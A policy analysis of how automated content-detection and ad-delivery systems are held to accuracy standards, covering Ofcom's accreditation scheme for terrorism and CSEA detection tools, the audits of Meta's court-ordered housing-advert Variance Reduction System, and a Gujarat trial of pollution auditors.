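The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, require an online service to use a particular tool against terrorism content or child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Ofcom or a body it appoints must first accredit the tool against minimum standards of accuracy. Ofcom says it knows of no other regulator that has tried this. Auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, examine moderation software that is already running.

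### From advice to order

Ofcom consulted on the standards from December 2024 and sent its advice to the government on 8 May 2026. The Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology then had to approve and publish them, and did so on 4 September 2026 as *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026). CSEA (child sexual exploitation and abuse) is a wider term than CSAM and includes grooming messages, links to abuse images and manuals for abusers.

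Developers can now apply to have their products accredited, but accreditation is voluntary. If a product is accredited, Ofcom may consider issuing a Technology Notice, which orders a particular service to use it. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) explains that accreditation is not an endorsement and does not mean that Ofcom will order anyone to use the product.

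Before issuing a notice, Ofcom must obtain a report from an independent expert, send the company a warning, and give it a chance to respond. Ofcom must also find the notice necessary and proportionate, taking into account how common the unlawful content is on the service and what the company already does about it.

The Act also allows a second kind of notice, which tells a company to develop or find a suitable tool. Ofcom sets out the legal differences:

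| | Notice to use an accredited tool | Notice to develop or source a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Content covered | Terrorism content posted publicly; CSEA content in public or private | CSEA content only, in public or private |
| What the company must do | Run the tool, with or without human moderators | Make its best endeavours to develop or find a tool that meets the standards |
| Accreditation needed first | Yes | No |
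| Time limit | Up to 36 months, after a period to comply | A reasonable period for each step |
| Free expression and privacy law | The Act requires Ofcom to consider them | Ofcom says it would typically consider them |

The second kind matters most where no adequate tool exists. A company could then have to pay for research that might fail, although Ofcom must consider the company's size and the state of the technology when setting deadlines.

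Ofcom is very unlikely to have accredited any product yet or ordered a company to use one. Its annual report for 2025 describes only preparatory work, and no product could be accredited before the standards came out in September 2026. Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), by the consultancy PUBLIC, estimates that setting up the scheme would take 6 to 14 months and each application another 4 to 9 months. Even if Ofcom had started setting up the scheme on the day it sent its advice, the shortest of these estimates would put the first accreditation in March 2027. In May, Ofcom had not yet decided whether to assess products itself or appoint somebody else.

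### What an applicant has to show

The details below come from the draft standards attached to Ofcom's May advice. The Secretary of State could change the draft before publication. It sets up an audit of documents, in which nobody at Ofcom runs the software. The developer answers a series of questions and supplies evidence. An assessor gives each answer 5 points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, 1 point if it has notable limitations, and none if it is missing or appears misleading.

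The questions fall under 16 objectives, grouped into four principles:

| Principle | What the developer documents | Weight in overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Error rates, quality of the test data, repeatability, comparison with expert human judgement | 30% |
| Fairness | Checks for bias, handling of data, whether others can understand the tool's decisions | 30% |
| Robustness | Secure development, stable performance over time, recovery from failures, reliable operation across services and devices, resistance to evasion | 30% |
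| Maintainability | Management of updates, quality checks, data retention, customer feedback | 10% |

The score for an objective or a principle is the share of available points that the developer earned:

score = 100 × points earned / (5 × number of questions)

To pass, a product needs at least 80 on the objective called Performance Metrics, 40 on each of the other objectives, 60 on each principle and 60 overall. The overall minimum is redundant, because a weighted average of four principle scores of at least 60 cannot be below 60. It was not redundant in the 2024 proposal, which required only 50 on each principle. Ofcom later raised that to 60 and added the minimum for each objective.

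None of these numbers is a maximum error rate. A score of 80 on Performance Metrics means the developer documented its tests well, not that the tool is right 80% of the time. The false positive rate is the only measure every developer must report. Ofcom's sample questions also mention precision, recall and several other measures, but developers have some choice among them.

The false positive rate is a sensible measure to require at this stage because precision depends on how much unlawful material a service carries, and Ofcom does not yet know which service might have to use the tool. But the false positive rate also depends on which harmless items are in the test. A tool that never flags landscapes may still flag family beach photographs or legal pornography. To get full marks on the sample questions, a tool therefore needs large and varied tests, with false positives broken down by type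 of content.

The draft sets no numerical threshold that would, for example, accept one false flag per million harmless items but reject one per thousand, so a developer could thoroughly document a poor rate. It requires results showing that the tool can detect the unlawful content, and evidence that the developer used those results to judge the tool suitable for its intended setting. An assessor could reject a tool with a terrible rate on that basis, but two assessors could reasonably disagree about what rate is acceptable.

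The scoring also allows weaker evidence than a score of 80 seems to require. Ofcom's sample has five questions on Performance Metrics, worth 25 points in total, so a developer needs 20 points and can get them with four perfect answers and a zero. The zero could be for the first question, which asks for the false positive rate. Ofcom would presumably not allow this, since it calls that rate mandatory, but the formula alone does not prevent it. The real questions may also differ from the sample. For a whole principle, a developer that earns 5 points on half its answers and 1 point on the others scores exactly 60.

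### Test data that few people may hold

In *Technology Notices to deal with terrorism content and/or CSEA content* (2024), Ofcom originally considered independent performance testing as a second stage for products that had passed the audit. Ofcom or an outside laboratory would have tested all products of the same type on the same data. The pass mark would have been based on the results of earlier rounds, so it would have risen as the tools improved.

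Ofcom explained that such a test would need unlawful material as well as harmless material. The need for unlawful material is the main practical obstacle, because possessing CSAM is a crime and only a few organisations may lawfully handle it. A laboratory would need formal agreements with one of them, strict access controls and secure premises. Many of the people PUBLIC interviewed favoured keeping the images on the laboratory's own machines rather than in the cloud. Developers of CSAM detection tools would have handed over their software in a sealed package that could run on the images without giving the developers access to them.

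PUBLIC estimated that the audit alone would cost £233,000 to £1.8 million in the first year and £146,000 to £628,000 a year after that. With independent testing, it estimated £1.2 million to £9.3 million in the first year and £340,000 to £1.1 million a year after that. It expected 40 to 80 applicants in each accreditation period.

By May 2026 Ofcom had dropped the idea of mandatory independent testing and backed the audit, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). Ofcom reasoned that testing would raise costs for everyone and discourage developers from applying. If nobody applied, or nobody passed, Ofcom could not order any service to use a tool. It therefore tried to keep the standards "no higher than is necessary".

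That is a real risk in a voluntary scheme, but the decision has a serious drawback. Without the testing, the accuracy figures come from the companies that want to sell the software. Some independent evidence may still reach Ofcom, because the sample questions reserve full marks on overall performance for results that somebody else has verified, but the developer would choose and pay the verifier. The testing would have added roughly £1 million to £7.5 million in costs in the first year and under £500,000 a year after that, which is not much for a check on software that might scan millions of people's private messages.

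Several respondents wanted firmer rules for developers' own tests. The National Crime Agency, which investigates serious crime and receives British reports of CSAM, suggested fixing the ratio of unlawful to harmless items and testing every product on the same data, including real abuse images. Videntifier, which makes hash matching software, wanted a standard test database. Google, by contrast, asked for flexibility over which measures to submit and wanted Ofcom to use figures that platforms already publish under the Digital Services Act.

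Ofcom mostly sided with Google. It will accept the Digital Services Act figures as evidence, although they depend heavily on which items each platform chose to test. It declined to prescribe a test database because it could not easily tell whether a developer had adjusted the data or the results to make its product look better. This is a good reason not to rely on a standard test that developers run themselves, but it applies even more strongly to tests that they also design. Independent testing would have solved both problems.

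The shortage of lawful test data affects developers too. Some have built CSAM detection tools without seeing the images, by sending their software to an organisation that is legally allowed to hold them. The draft tells these developers to ask for a summary or find other evidence. If they still have no evidence and Ofcom accepts the reason, Ofcom leaves the question, or even the whole objective, out of the score.

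Excusing a developer from questions it cannot lawfully answer is fair, but it removes evidence from the cases outsiders already know least about. In an extreme case, Ofcom could leave out both objectives that deal with bias. The product's fairness score would then depend entirely on the third objective, whether Ofcom and the companies likely to use the tool can understand its decisions. A tool can be easy to understand and still make more mistakes with pictures of dark-skinned children than with pictures of other children. Ofcom's sample questions make it less likely that both objectives would be left out, because they excuse a developer from only some of the questions about bias.

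### New versions and unfamiliar services

A document audit can cover changes in accuracy over time, and the draft does so fairly thoroughly. Developers must show that performance is stable, that they monitor any decline and that they manage updates. In the sample questions, a study of performance lasting less than six months earns 1 point, and studies of over a year are preferred. Another sample question is how the developer checks that retraining has not introduced new biases.

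Ofcom has not yet decided what happens to an accreditation when the software changes. Its feasibility study mentions a proposal to keep accreditation valid for four years. PUBLIC suggested tying accreditation to a specific version. The old version would keep its approval after a significant update, but the updated product would need a new accreditation before Ofcom could order anyone to use it. This approach would require a definition of a significant update. Cyacomb, another developer, asked Ofcom which changes would invalidate an accreditation, and Ofcom replied that it would consider this when setting up the scheme.

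Developers retrain classifiers often, so it matters whether retraining counts as a significant change. Companies under a notice may have to keep running an outdated model while a better one waits months for approval if every retraining counts. If none does, Ofcom could end up requiring software very different from the product it assessed. A notice can also last for three years, so one issued in the last year of a four-year accreditation could outlast it. Ofcom must review the company's compliance before the notice ends, but that review does not have to repeat the accuracy audit.

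X, the social network, wanted tools to be evaluated continuously on its own service rather than on hypothetical ones. Ofcom replied that it cannot know at the accreditation stage where it might require a tool. Before it issues a notice, it expects to look at the false positive rate again, but it has said only that it will consider in each case whether an independent compatibility test is appropriate. Such a test could provide much of what the audit lacks, because it could use the service's own content, with a realistic share of unlawful items.

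Cyacomb also suggested accrediting hash matching in general, so that each vendor would not have to apply separately. Ofcom was right to refuse, because error rates can vary greatly between hash matching products, and between thresholds for the same product. Even PhotoDNA's claimed error rate is poorly documented.

### Private messages and encryption

The strongest objections in the consultation concerned private messages. The Act lets Ofcom require services to scan these messages for CSEA content and does not exempt end-to-end encrypted services, where a tool would probably have to run on the user's device.

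X argued that software cannot look for specific content without compromising encryption. Another respondent wanted Ofcom to automatically reject any tool that would weaken encryption. The Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, ran a campaign asking Ofcom to score the dangers that scanning tools themselves create. One such danger is that an attacker could reconstruct abuse images from their hashes, a risk the Internet Society also raised. Chayn, which supports survivors of abuse, feared that notices would create new security risks and endanger encrypted services.

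Ofcom answered that accreditation measures accuracy "in the abstract". It will consider privacy, security and free expression when it decides whether to issue a notice, because it won't know which service and what content are involved until then. It declined to rule out any type of technology in advance, since the Act doesn't rule any out. It took no position on whether a suitable tool for encrypted services exists, and accepted that there may be none.

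Several groups, including Big Brother Watch, wanted accreditation to include a human rights impact assessment. REPHRAIN, a British research centre, had set a precedent with the framework it used to evaluate CSAM tools for encrypted services. Ofcom said its principles closely match that framework, but that a rights assessment should be part of the decision on a notice. This is partly reasonable, because a tool's effect on rights depends on where it runs.

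Accuracy also depends on where the tool runs. An old phone has less memory and processing power than a company's servers, so the tool may have to use a smaller model there. The draft partly covers this by requiring evidence that the tool works reliably on the devices it was designed for, but it doesn't address human review. A moderator on an ordinary service can open a flagged picture and reject a mistake. The company behind an encrypted service can't see the picture unless the tool sends it a copy, so checking for a false positive would expose a private message.

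Accreditation could also carry more weight than Ofcom intends. The NSPCC, a children's charity, and the Internet Watch Foundation, the British hotline for CSAM, wanted it to become a recognised quality mark. Ofcom said it is not meant to be one. But according to PUBLIC, developers are willing to apply only if accreditation brings them commercial benefits such as credibility and easier sales. Any company that passes will probably advertise it, and buyers may not realise that the pass was based on paperwork.

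### Codes of practice without accreditation

British services are more likely to run filters because of Ofcom's codes of practice than because of a notice. The codes describe measures for meeting safety duties, and a service that follows the relevant measures counts as complying with those duties. A service may take a different approach, but it must keep a record explaining how that approach meets the duties. Most companies will probably find it easier to follow the code, so the filters it describes are mandatory in practice.

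The first codes on illegal content took effect on 17 March 2025. Under these codes, certain services should compare publicly posted images with hashes of known CSAM and detect links to such material. Providers have to balance precision against recall when they configure hash matching, and people have to review an appropriate proportion of the matches. The codes do not quantify either requirement.

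In June 2025 Ofcom proposed that providers also assess whether tools exist that are "sufficiently accurate, effective and free from bias" to find other unlawful content, including new child sexual abuse images, and use them if so. On 16 November 2026 it announced rules that add tools for detecting previously unseen child sexual abuse material.

The two routes differ in who judges the accuracy of a tool:

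| | Codes of practice | Notice to use an accredited tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | All services, or certain kinds | One named company |
| What Ofcom specifies | A kind of technology | One or more specific products |
| Private messages | Excluded | Included for CSEA content |
| Who judges accuracy | The company that uses the tool | Ofcom or a body it appoints |
| Minimum standards of accuracy | Do not apply | Apply |

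The stricter check therefore covers a power that Ofcom may seldom use, while services can choose their own tools for detecting previously unidentified CSAM without accreditation. These tools most need checking. In the companies' reports under the EU's temporary scanning rules, moderators rejected a far larger share of Yubo's flags for new images and grooming than of Google's hash matches.

Some of this difference is justified. The codes exclude private messages, so a mistake exposes less, and companies have more freedom to replace a bad tool. Several respondents also argued that the best detection software is built in-house for a particular platform, and an accreditation scheme for products would not suit it well. But companies are judging their own software, and they can save money by flagging too little or reduce their regulatory risk by flagging too much. If they had to publish their test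 results, others could see which error each company had favoured.

The June 2025 proposals, published only three months after the first codes took effect, also included extending hash matching beyond CSAM to terrorism content and intimate images shared without consent, and applying the existing CSAM measure to more services. This expansion was proposed in an open consultation, so it is not the covert scope creep that critics fear most.

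Matching software can easily be used with a new list, but the accuracy of its results does not carry over, because a file can match perfectly and still be lawful. An image of child abuse is unlawful almost wherever it appears. Sharing an intimate image is unlawful only if the person shown did not consent, which nobody can tell from the picture. Posting a terrorist video may be an offence when a supporter does it and lawful when a journalist does.

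### The shared database of terrorism hashes

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, runs the best-known hash database for terrorism content. When a member company identifies terrorist material, it can add the hash to the database. Other members look for matches on their own services and decide how to handle them under their own rules. The companies share only the hashes, so a member cannot tell from an entry what the original material shows.

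Very little is publicly known about how many entries are wrong. One respondent to Ofcom's consultation, whose name Ofcom withheld, referred to "multiple cases of inaccurate classifications and false positives" in outside databases such as GIFCT's. Ofcom's summary gives no examples or numbers, so the claim justifies investigation but doesn't establish an error rate. The respondent wanted the process of adding entries to be transparent and effectively overseen.

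Civil liberties groups have long made similar demands. They worry that one company's mistake can spread to all the others through the database, and that people whose posts disappear cannot find out that a shared hash was the cause. Members can review a match before acting on it, which gives some protection, but a small service may join because it has too few moderators to judge terrorist material itself.

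Terrorism content would also be harder to audit than the American CSAM list, where Concentrix could compare every file with a single legal definition. Google told Ofcom that countries and companies define terrorism content differently. Under the British Act, a post counts as terrorism content if it amounts to one of a list of offences, such as encouraging terrorism or supporting a banned organisation. An auditor could check whether a video came from a banned organisation, but not whether every future copy would be unlawful.

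Accreditation would not fill this gap, because Ofcom assesses the matching product and not the database that the product uses. Videntifier suggested accrediting high-quality databases as well, but Ofcom declined. Ofcom says it would consider errors in a database when deciding whether to issue a notice, and could then require the company to use a particular database. Ofcom would need error figures to choose well, and nobody has yet published them for GIFCT's list.

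## Meta's court-ordered correction of housing adverts

Ofcom's accreditation standards contain no maximum error rate. In the United States, however, a settlement between the Justice Department and Meta led to numerical limits for an automated system that helps determine who sees housing adverts on Facebook and Instagram.

The system doesn't remove or block anything, and it typically fails by showing an advert to a lopsided audience rather than by wrongly flagging a post. It belongs with the filters because a court judgment required Meta to build it, agree numerical targets for it and let an outside reviewer check the results. None of the filters described so far was subject to all three requirements.

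### The lawsuit and the settlement

The US Fair Housing Act bans discrimination in housing, including in adverts, on grounds such as race, sex, religion and disability. The Justice Department sued Meta under the Act in June 2022. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* describes the suit as the government's first use of the Act to challenge algorithmic bias.

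Two of the allegations concerned the tools advertisers used to choose their audience. The third concerned Meta's own software, which decides who in that audience sees the advert. A landlord could aim an advert at everyone in a city and still reach mostly white users, because the software predicted they were more likely to respond.

Meta denied wrongdoing but settled at once, and the court entered the settlement as a judgment on 27 June 2022. According to the Justice Department's page on the case, the company paid $115,054, then the maximum penalty under the Act. It also had to stop using one of its targeting tools for housing adverts and develop what became the Variance Reduction System. In January 2023 the two sides agreed on targets for the system, which the court adopted as an order. Court oversight was to last until 27 June 2026.

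The system works only on adverts that Meta has identified as housing adverts. Advertisers have to declare them, and Meta looks for undeclared ones. An advert that Meta misses gets no correction and doesn't count towards the targets. The settlement required Meta to check a sample of adverts every four months and report how many it had wrongly classified as housing or missed.

### How the system changes an advert's audience

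Whenever Meta has space to show a user an advert, its software holds an auction among the adverts aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks them:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + advert quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on a link. Most advertisers set only a total budget, and Meta's software bids on their behalf. If the software predicts that women will click on an advert more often than men, the advert wins more auctions to be shown to women, even if the advertiser wanted to reach both equally.

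The Variance Reduction System multiplies the bid by an additional factor. While a housing advert is running, the system regularly measures the sex and estimated race of the people who have seen it. A machine learning model then raises or lowers the bid for each potential viewer, to bring the actual audience closer to the one the advertiser could have reached. The model uses a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest measurement, but does not receive the viewer's sex or race. Advertisers do not learn the factor or its effect on what they pay.

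Meta takes users' sex from their profiles. It does not store their race, so it estimates race from surname and zip code with a statistical method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It assigns a user to a racial group if the method gives at least a 50% probability that the user belongs to that group.

### Variance and coverage

The settlement compares two sets of percentages. The first describes the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one advert of any kind on Meta's platforms in the previous 30 days. People who saw more adverts in that period count for more. The second describes the advert's impressions, which are the individual occasions on which it appeared on somebody's screen. Variance measures the distance between the two:

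variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivery share|

Suppose that the eligible audience is half men and half women, but 40% of the impressions go to men and 60% to women:

variance = ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1, or 10%

To match the eligible audience, Meta would have to move a tenth of the impressions from women to men.

The calculation for race uses four groups: White, Hispanic, African American and Other. The variance can be low even when a small group loses a large part of its share. If Black users make up 10% of the eligible audience but none of them see the advert, and their share goes to White users, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. An advert that no Black user saw could therefore pass the looser of the settlement's two thresholds.

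Those thresholds are 10% and 5%, and coverage is the share of housing adverts that stay within them. The targets rose in three steps during 2023 and then stayed the same. The table compares the final targets with the coverage Meta reported for two periods:

| Adverts counted | Variance | Target | September to December 2023 | May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 or more impressions | Sex, within 10% | 90.2% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
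| | Sex, within 5% | 78.3% | 83.8% | 86.3% |
| | Estimated race, within 10% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| | Estimated race, within 5% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 64.0% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex, within 10% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| | Sex, within 5% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| | Estimated race, within 10% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| | Estimated race, within 5% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

For estimated race, the targets required only 56.8% of adverts with 300 or more impressions to stay within 5%. Almost a fifth could exceed 10% by any amount.

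Meta met every target in both periods, and its coverage for race improved. Part of the improvement may come from a change in which adverts were counted. In 2023 the figures included only adverts that began and ended within the same four months, but from 2024 they also included adverts that had started earlier.

### What Guidehouse checked

Meta proposed Guidehouse, a consulting firm, as the independent reviewer, and the Justice Department agreed. Imana and colleagues report that Meta also pays for the reviews, as audited companies usually do.

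The 30 October 2024 edition of Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* covers May to August of that year. Meta supplied one row of data for each housing advert, giving the potential and actual impressions for each sex and racial group. Guidehouse applied the variance formula to every row and calculated the coverage. Each of its eight results differed from Meta's by 0.0%.

This shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly. It is weak evidence for anything else, because both companies applied the same formula to the same rows. If Meta had counted the impressions wrongly, Guidehouse would have reproduced the mistake.

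Guidehouse could not check the counts against records of individual users, which it describes as "not available". It therefore created ten million imaginary users, with surnames, areas and sexes, and 10,000 imaginary housing adverts. Meta ran these through its sampling software, which it needs because it measures the eligible audience from a sample of about 6,000 users for each advert. Guidehouse drew its own samples for comparison. Both companies also estimated the imaginary users' race and calculated variance and coverage. These tests and the real data led to six observations:

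| Observation | Evidence in the review |
|---|---|
| Meta's samples look random | Women made up 56.66% of the imaginary audience and of both companies' samples |
| A sample can give a different coverage from the whole audience | For sex within 5%, coverage was 79.43% for the whole audience and 78.85% in Meta's samples |
| Random noise, which Meta adds to protect privacy, can change coverage | It can raise coverage if many adverts are just above a threshold or have few impressions |
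| Coverage depends on the 50% cut-off for estimating race | Results for the imaginary users were sensitive to the cut-off |
| Some real samples were too small | For 99.93% of adverts, every daily sample had at least 75% of the requested users |
| Some impressions were missing from the calculation | For 1.67% of adverts, the total by sex and the total by race differed by more than 20% |

Guidehouse concluded that none of these affected Meta's compliance. Its case is convincing for the last two, because it recalculated coverage as if all the affected adverts had failed. The largest drop, for race within 10%, was from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the 80.1% target. The sampling difference in the second row worked slightly against Meta.

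The reasoning on race is less convincing. Guidehouse accepted the 50% cut-off because it is common in research, industry and regulation, and confirmed that Meta applied the estimation method the same way Guidehouse did. Neither point shows that the method puts users in the right group, and its estimates could not be checked against users' actual race because Meta does not hold that data. Imana and colleagues cite research finding that such estimates can be highly inaccurate and that ignoring their errors can make disparities look smaller.

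The tests with imaginary users led Meta to discover a fault in its sampling software. According to the 1 March edition of Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), Meta was investigating the test results when it found that the software had been returning too few real users. Between 24 November and 31 December 2023, about one sample in ten contained less than 75% of the users requested. Meta had no sampling data for the rest of the four months, so Guidehouse extrapolated from those five weeks and concluded that Meta had still met its targets. The recalculation for that period had shown a difference of 0.0%, as usual, and would not have revealed the fault.

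### What the reviewer could not see

Guidehouse had no direct access to Meta's internal data and ran no adverts of its own, according to Imana and colleagues. It also received no information about costs, so it could not have noticed if the system made housing adverts more expensive.

Imana and colleagues add that Meta did not tell the reviewer how much random noise it used. But Guidehouse, which was the reviewer and so is in a better position to know, writes that the January 2023 agreement defines the noise settings. The noise still makes an outside check harder, because Meta could attribute a discrepancy to it.

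The reviewer's formal position was stronger. When the Justice Department announced the targets, it said that Meta had to provide any information needed to verify compliance, and that the court would settle disputes about this. The Clearinghouse's copy of the court docket, last updated in November 2025, lists no such dispute. The most likely reason is that Guidehouse only had to verify that Meta met the agreed numbers, and the aggregated data were enough to recalculate them.

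### A test with paired adverts

Imana and colleagues at Princeton and the University of Southern California tested the system as ordinary advertisers. They ran each advert once with a housing declaration, which switches the system on, and once without.

The researchers could not do this with real housing adverts, because running one without declaring it as housing would break Meta's rules. Instead, they used adverts for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Some of these were likely to attract a skewed audience without correction. The researchers built audiences from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white voters and of men and women. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an advert, but it does report their region. The researchers chose only Black voters in some regions and only white voters in others,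 so that a viewer's region revealed their race.

Each advert ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and received about 1,500 impressions on average. Six adverts, three audiences and separate tests for race and gender made 36 pairs.

The system clearly reduced variance by race, from above 10% in all 18 pairs to below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by gender needed less correction. It was already within 5% in 15 of the 18 undeclared adverts (83%), close to the 84.5% that the settlement requires for adverts this size with the system running. These were not typical housing adverts, but the gender targets may have required little more than Meta's ordinary delivery would have achieved.

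With the system on, adverts reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. In four of six tests with the hair product advert, both groups being compared saw less of it.

One step in the method may make the system look better than it is. The researchers did not know the eligible shares that Meta used, so they estimated them by averaging the results of all the adverts run with the system on. Those adverts were bound to be fairly close to their own average. But the researchers also checked how many people in each group Meta's software had matched to accounts. The matched people were 43% Black and 57% white, almost the same as the estimate of 42% and 58%, so a serious distortion is unlikely.

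The study is also limited to one state, two racial groups and very small budgets. The paired adverts went to different audiences so that they would not compete with each other, but this meant they faced different competition from other advertisers. If declaring an advert as housing also changes something else about its delivery, some of the extra cost may not come from the system. The researchers later corrected their figures for men's reach and costs, but their conclusions did not change.

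Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, for which the settlement set no targets. The researchers also ran the hair product advert under these labels. Its audience was 60–65% Black without any correction, 43–44% when it was declared as housing, and 55–60% when it was declared as a job or credit advert. Variance stayed above 10% under the job and credit labels. The test was small, with one advert and three audiences, but it suggests that the binding targets made a difference.

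### Meeting the targets without widening access

The settlement was meant to stop people from missing housing adverts because of their race or sex. Imana and colleagues identify three ways Meta could meet the targets without achieving this.

The targets count impressions, but what matters to someone looking for a home is whether they see the advert at all. If an advert appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each sex has half the impressions, and the variance is zero for an evenly split eligible audience. The Justice Department's account of its complaint describes a gap between the users who could see an advert and those who did, so the measure is narrower than the problem it was meant to solve.

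Coverage also gives every advert the same weight, so one with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million. Meta could correct the small adverts and leave the largest ones alone. To estimate how much this might matter, the researchers used nearly 33,000 American political adverts from Meta's public archive, with 1.3 billion impressions in total. The target for race within 10% lets 19% of the larger adverts fail. If those were the adverts with the most impressions, the target would leave out 78.9% of all impressions, compared with about 19% if they were chosen at random.

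There is no evidence that Meta did this, and its reported figures slightly suggest the opposite, since coverage was higher for adverts with more than 1,000 impressions than for the wider group. But those figures don't show what coverage was for adverts with a million impressions. Guidehouse could have checked by weighting each advert by its number of impressions, which it already had.

The third gap is that Meta can meet the targets by reducing one group's access without improving another's, which the researchers call levelling down. Suppose the eligible audience is half women and half men, and an advert would normally appear 600 times to women and 400 times to men. Cutting the women's impressions to 400 brings the variance to zero, but the advert reaches no additional men. The results for the hair product advert suggest this happens in practice.

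Upturn, a technology and civil rights group, published an explainer based on the study. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that the system covers only race and gender, although the law also prohibits discrimination on grounds such as disability and national origin. The system also measures race and gender separately, so an advert that reached only white women and Black men could have perfect scores for both, even though no Black women or white men saw it.

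Ebadolahi also argues that a fairness target should not depend on how a platform delivered adverts in the past. The eligible audience does, because it counts people in proportion to the adverts they have recently seen. If Meta showed a group fewer adverts of every kind, that group's eligible share would shrink, and Meta could under-deliver a housing advert to the group to the same extent without creating any variance.

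Most of these gaps would be easy to narrow. The researchers recommend measuring variance by the number of people reached and applying the coverage targets separately to small and large adverts. They also suggest requiring that total impressions not fall.

The researchers also tested an alternative that split a $20 budget equally among separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In most of the 36 comparisons with Meta's system, this reached more people in every group at a lower cost per person. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, and few advertisers know their audience's race, so Meta would have to split the budget using its own estimates. The researchers present the alternative as evidence that making an audience fairer doesn't have to make it smaller, rather than as a finished replacement for Meta's system.

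Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have responded publicly to the study. In January 2023, before the first review, the department said it had concluded that the system would "substantially reduce the variances" in housing adverts. The paired adverts support that statement. Kristen Clarke, then head of the department's civil rights division, made a broader promise to hold Meta accountable by ensuring that the system "addresses and eliminates discriminatory delivery". The paired adverts don't support that promise, and the agreed targets allowed a substantial share of adverts to remain skewed.

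### After the fifth review

The Justice Department published five Guidehouse reviews between June 2023 and October 2024, with an update to the last that December. Meta still had to report every four months until the settlement ended, so at the earlier pace three more reviews would have appeared during 2025. In December 2025, the department's page listed only the five. Guidehouse may have written later reviews that the department did not post, but the public has no reviewed figures for any period after August 2024.

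It is also unclear whether court oversight ended on 27 June 2026, as scheduled. The Clearinghouse's docket lists no request for an extension as of November 2025, and neither side appears to have announced one since or published a final assessment. The obligations probably lapsed then. If so, Meta has since been free to change the system's settings or switch it off without telling the court.

Meta's advertising help page still had a special category for housing in September 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. This is weak evidence that the Variance Reduction System is still running, because Meta had already agreed in a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, to identify and restrict housing adverts.

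An outsider could find out by repeating the paired test, as long as declaring an advert as housing still has an effect. Running all 36 pairs would cost $1,440 at $20 an advert.

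## What studies of compulsory audits found

Meta proposed the firm that reviewed its housing advert system, and it pays for the reviews. Companies nearly everywhere choose and pay their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason not to upset their clients. The best evidence on how much this distorts audit reports comes from an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India.

### A randomised trial of pollution auditors

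Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke, and reports to the state's pollution control board. The board could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were therefore probably skipping some of the measurements.

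Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, they made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900).
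- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how close an auditor's readings came to the colleges' readings. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated readings at a sample of these plants too, so the researchers could compare the two systems:

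| | Plant hires the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Smoke particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Smoke particle readings just under the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. At plants that hired their own auditors, the auditors reported only 7% of smoke particle readings above the limit, while the colleges reported 59%.

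The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. The improvement therefore came from the auditors' incentives, not just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because only the dirtiest plants made large cuts. These plants were the most likely to be punished if their readings were reported truthfully. The board threatened closure or cut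 off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The size of the reduction is less certain than the improvement in reporting. A few very high readings at plants outside the new system contributed to the estimated reduction, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network the researchers belong to, describes a 28% reduction in "air and water pollutants", which makes the effect sound broader than the trial found.

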